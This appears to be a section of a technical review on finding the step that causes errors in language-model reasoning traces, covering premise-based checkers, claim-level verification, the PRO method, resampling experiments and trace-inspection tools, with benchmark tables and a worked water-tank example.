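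To test the method, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, solve problems from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with four premise labels and five error labels, so the labels are good but not exact.

Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the labelled premises, but 19% to 30% of those it listed were unnecessary. Extra premises do little harm, but the check can miss an error when a needed premise is left out. In the trace that lost the constant −24, for example, the faulty summary line could pass the check if its list of premises omitted the line containing −24.

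The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in wrong GSM8K solutions:

| Checking model | Text it could see | Correct steps (%) | Native errors (%) | Accumulation errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Everything so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | Everything so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

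The gain is largest for accumulation errors, but that comparison is slightly uneven. With premises, a program assigns the accumulation label by following the premise links, while the model given the full context has to assign it unaided. The gains of 14 and 7 points for native errors are a better measure of how much the restricted view helps, and native errors are the ones an analyst needs to find.

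Restricting what the checker sees also causes more false alarms. On correct solutions to MATH problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and that of the 8B version fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. At 77.9% accuracy, a checker would wrongly flag about 31 steps in a trace of 140 correct ones. Small models therefore make poor checkers even with the right premises.

### Shorter verdicts on smaller claims

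Writing a justification for every step uses many tokens. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides steps into single claims and asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict on each. The model is given the question and the claims it has already accepted, votes three times on each new claim, and stops at the first one it rejects. In the tank trace, it should stop at S2.

They tested this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first wrong step. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the marked step. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the checker:

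| Method | F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole solution once | 45.2 | 177 |
| Voting over eight such readings | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts on single claims | 61.4 | 28 |

The token counts evidently cover only the checker's output, since the problem and solution alone would usually take more than 28 tokens. The table leaves out the extra computation needed to reread the earlier claims for every verdict. The paper's main results list a score of 69.0 for the yes-or-no version, but its ablation lists that score for a version that uses more computation because it reasons before each verdict.

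The gain also depends on the checker. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average was 58.0 for both single claims and eight votes. Single claims did worse than eight votes on the easy GSM8K problems (70.5 against 82.9) and better on the hardest set (50.7 against 43.0).

### Errors that surface later than they arise

Some wrong steps look fine until their consequences appear. Suppose the question says that the 40-litre tank starts three quarters full, and the model writes:

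- The tank starts with 40 litres.
- 24 litres drain away, so 16 remain.
- The tank started three quarters full, so it has lost 30 − 16 = 14 litres.

A careful checker would reject the first line, but a hasty one might accept it because the question mentions 40 litres. The hasty checker might then notice a problem only in the last line, where the loss of 14 litres contradicts the 24 litres that drained away.

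Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method called PRO for such cases. It works on blocks of reasoning:

1. Check whether each block follows from the question and the accepted text before it, and whether it is a valid basis for the next block.
2. If a block passes the first test but fails the second, divide it and its successor into finer steps and check them again.
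3. Draw up a list of up to five possible origins, including the place where the inconsistency appeared.
4. Rewrite each candidate correctly and repeat both tests on the new version.
5. Choose a candidate based on the order of the steps, the place of the inconsistency and the results of the rewriting.

The rewriting in item 4 could make the test count against the step where the error began. After the checker changes S2 of the original tank trace to "3 × 8 = 24", S3 still subtracts 26, so the two steps no longer agree. Having the model regenerate the steps after S2 avoids this problem.

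Wang and colleagues compared PRO with three other methods on the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. GoV, one of the three, checks blocks in order without looking ahead. The table shows the percentage of faulty solutions in which each method found the first error:

| Checking model | Whole solution | Premise-augmented | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
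| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

PRO clearly outperformed GoV with only one of the four models, and with that model it accepted fewer correct solutions (90.7% against 97.4%). On medical reasoning, PRO found more errors than GoV with every model but again rejected more correct traces. With Qwen2.5-32B, it located 40.0% of the errors, against 27.6% for GoV, and accepted 71.1% of the correct traces, against 81.8%.

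Better evidence for looking ahead comes from number triangles, an addition task whose length the researchers could vary. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 1 point below GoV at the smallest size and 3.5, 7.5 and 9.9 points above it as the size increased. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, because an error passes through more steps in a larger triangle. But PRO's score fell from 98.4% to 56.5%, so it may work poorly on traces with over a hundred steps.

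In an ablation, PRO found only 44.9% of the errors without its final comparison of candidates, but 56.3% without any of its three additions. Detecting where the text stops making sense can therefore make localisation worse unless the checker also identifies which earlier step was responsible.

An analyst can prompt a model to find the step that caused a wrong answer. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this with a model's own failed solution. The prompt tells the model that the answer is wrong, instructs it not to solve the problem again, and asks for the number of the first step that it can't justify from the question and earlier verified steps. It also warns that a misreading or an unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps. Because the model has to name exactly one step, it will do so even if the trace contains several errors or none, so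 the step it names is only a possible cause.

### Correcting the step and counting answers

To test a suspect, the analyst compares continuations from the corrected step with continuations from the step as written. Here are invented results for the tank, with 20 continuations in each row:

| Text kept before the model continues | Answers of 14 | Answers of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 as written | 19 | 1 |
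| S1 and the corrected S2 | 1 | 19 |
| S1 only | 17 | 3 |

The first two rows show that the answer depends on the number in S2. Plain resampling, in the last row, would make S2 look almost harmless because the model usually repeats the mistake.

If the model uses the corrected 24 and still answers 14, the analyst leaves the correction in place and moves to the next suspected step, because a trace with two separate errors may reach the right answer only after both are corrected. For the same reason, it's better to count every change of answer than only changes to the right one. A change from 14 to 15 would show that S2 mattered and that another error remains.

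### What people need and what tools offer

Doing all this by hand is slow, so several research groups have built tools to help. *When the Chain Breaks*, the paper on ReasonDiag, began with an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom sometimes or often read traces. The researchers asked them to find and explain the errors in an example trace. Participants complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four couldn't follow conclusions back to their premises because the model corrected itself and changed direction. They checked claims by searching the web or relying on their own knowledge, and one asked for a tool that reviews each step and flags possible errors.

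ReasonDiag does this automatically. It selects the sentences that make a checkable claim and links them to premises with the method of Mukherjee and colleagues. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical steps, GPT-5 translates the sentences into formulas, and the Z3 solver tests them for consistency. Two diagrams show the links and the spread of errors.

On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught an average of 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. The researchers accept the false alarms because users would have to go back to the full text to find a missed error.

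About 44% of the false alarms were steps that depended on another wrongly flagged step. In one trace, the tool wrongly rejected a statement about sums of consecutive integers because its web search found a similar but different claim, and it then flagged 18 steps in a row. In such a run, it helps to check the first flagged step before reading the rest.

Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. One, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, worked on a 97-step trace and followed the links back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps, though one said that finding the cause still took a fair amount of reasoning. These ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool, because the study describes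 no comparison with plain text.

Felder and colleagues did make such a comparison for ReTrace, which groups a trace into phases with summaries. Eighteen people read traces from DeepSeek-R1 as plain text and in two visual layouts. With the layouts, they understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort. But the study did not test whether they could find an error. The researchers had earlier tried prototypes with four experts and dropped a diagram of nodes and links because its crossing lines made dense traces no easier to follow. Some users of ReasonDiag had the same trouble with its links.

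In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a tool that combines a hierarchical view with an automatic search for five kinds of problem, including logical errors and needless repetition. They tested it on 130 traces into which GPT-5.4 had inserted errors. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the checker, the overall F1 score was 82.3, but the tool found only 48% of the logical errors, and with Qwen3-32B it found 26%. Performance on natural errors may be lower still, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that checkers did better on errors a model had inserted. They warn that results from such tests are too optimistic.

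| Tool | People involved | Comparison with plain text | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 9 in a survey, 16 in interviews | No | Error detection on 13 traces, users' ratings |
| ReTrace | 4 in a pilot, 18 in the main study | Yes | Comprehension, effort and confidence |
| ReasoningLens | No user study | No | Error detection and structure on 130 traces |

It therefore remains unknown whether any of these tools helps people find the origin step more often than they would in plain text.

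### How the procedure fails

The checking model may make the same mistake. If it also calculates 3 × 8 as 26, it will accept S2, and three votes from the same model will probably repeat the error. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, and a model from a different family can check the rest. A formal solver such as Z3 doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it tests only the formulas that GPT-5 wrote, and GPT-5 may have misread the sentence.

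A later step may also repair a wrong one. The student who used ReasonDiag noticed errors that led to expressions of doubt and recalculation instead of spreading further. In such cases, a method that stops at the first false claim would pick an error the model later fixed. ProcessBench scores checkers on finding the first wrong step, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a checker can find the step that caused a wrong answer in a trace full of revisions. Before testing a suspected step, the analyst should look for a later line that replaces it.

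A correct answer can also rest on a wrong step. If the model wrote "3 × 8 = 26" and then "40 − 26 = 16", the two mistakes would cancel out. Someone who examined only wrong answers would miss this trace, and correcting S2 would leave the answer at 16. Rerunning the question with a draining time of 9 minutes might expose the faulty method, and so might checking a sample of traces with correct answers.

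A cause is hardest to find when the model never wrote it down. Every step may pass its check, or the step that fails may result from something the trace doesn't mention, such as the professor's opinion in the hint experiments. The analyst then has to vary the prompt as well as the trace.

*When the Chain Breaks* surveyed services and reported that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave developers only summaries of reasoning traces, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral offered the full text for at least some models. A summary may omit the faulty step, and an analyst can't restart the model from a step that the service doesn't show.

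### When attribution adds something to checking

An analyst can check whether a step is wrong, but many wrong steps don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the premises of every step in traces from reasoning models, found that 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The share that led to a wrong answer may be higher among failed traces, but a list of their errors would still include many that had no effect on the answer.

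In one ReasoningLens test case, for example, the problem is to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The trace contains two inserted errors, a wrong integral that leads to 1/2 and a misremembered formula that leads to 5/8. The final answer is still 1/4, which is correct. A checker would be right to flag both steps, but neither determined the answer.

An analyst can first rule out flagged steps that no chain of premises connects to the answer. But a premise link shows what the argument needs, which may differ from what the model used. Deleting the flagged step, as AttriCoT does, can reveal such a difference.

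A step can also matter without being wrong. ReasonDiag set aside 859 of the 2,030 sentences in its test traces because they made no checkable claim. Such sentences include plans and expressions of doubt, which had some of the largest effects in the resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues. In the tank trace, "I don't need to check this" after S2 would contain no calculation or false premise, but without it the model might have checked the product and corrected it. Xu and colleagues used Step-Saliency to look for the loss of earlier information, which happens in the model's internal computation and may not show in any single line.

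If every step passes, resampling can narrow the search. The analyst restarts the model several times from the middle of the trace and counts the correct answers. The decisive step probably comes later if correct answers are still common, and earlier if they are already rare. Halving the remaining part each time would narrow 144 steps to one in about eight rounds, which takes 160 continuations at 20 per round. This works only if the chance of a correct answer drops at one place. If it declines gradually, as it did under the professor's hint, the analyst should look for the cause in the prompt rather than in a single step.
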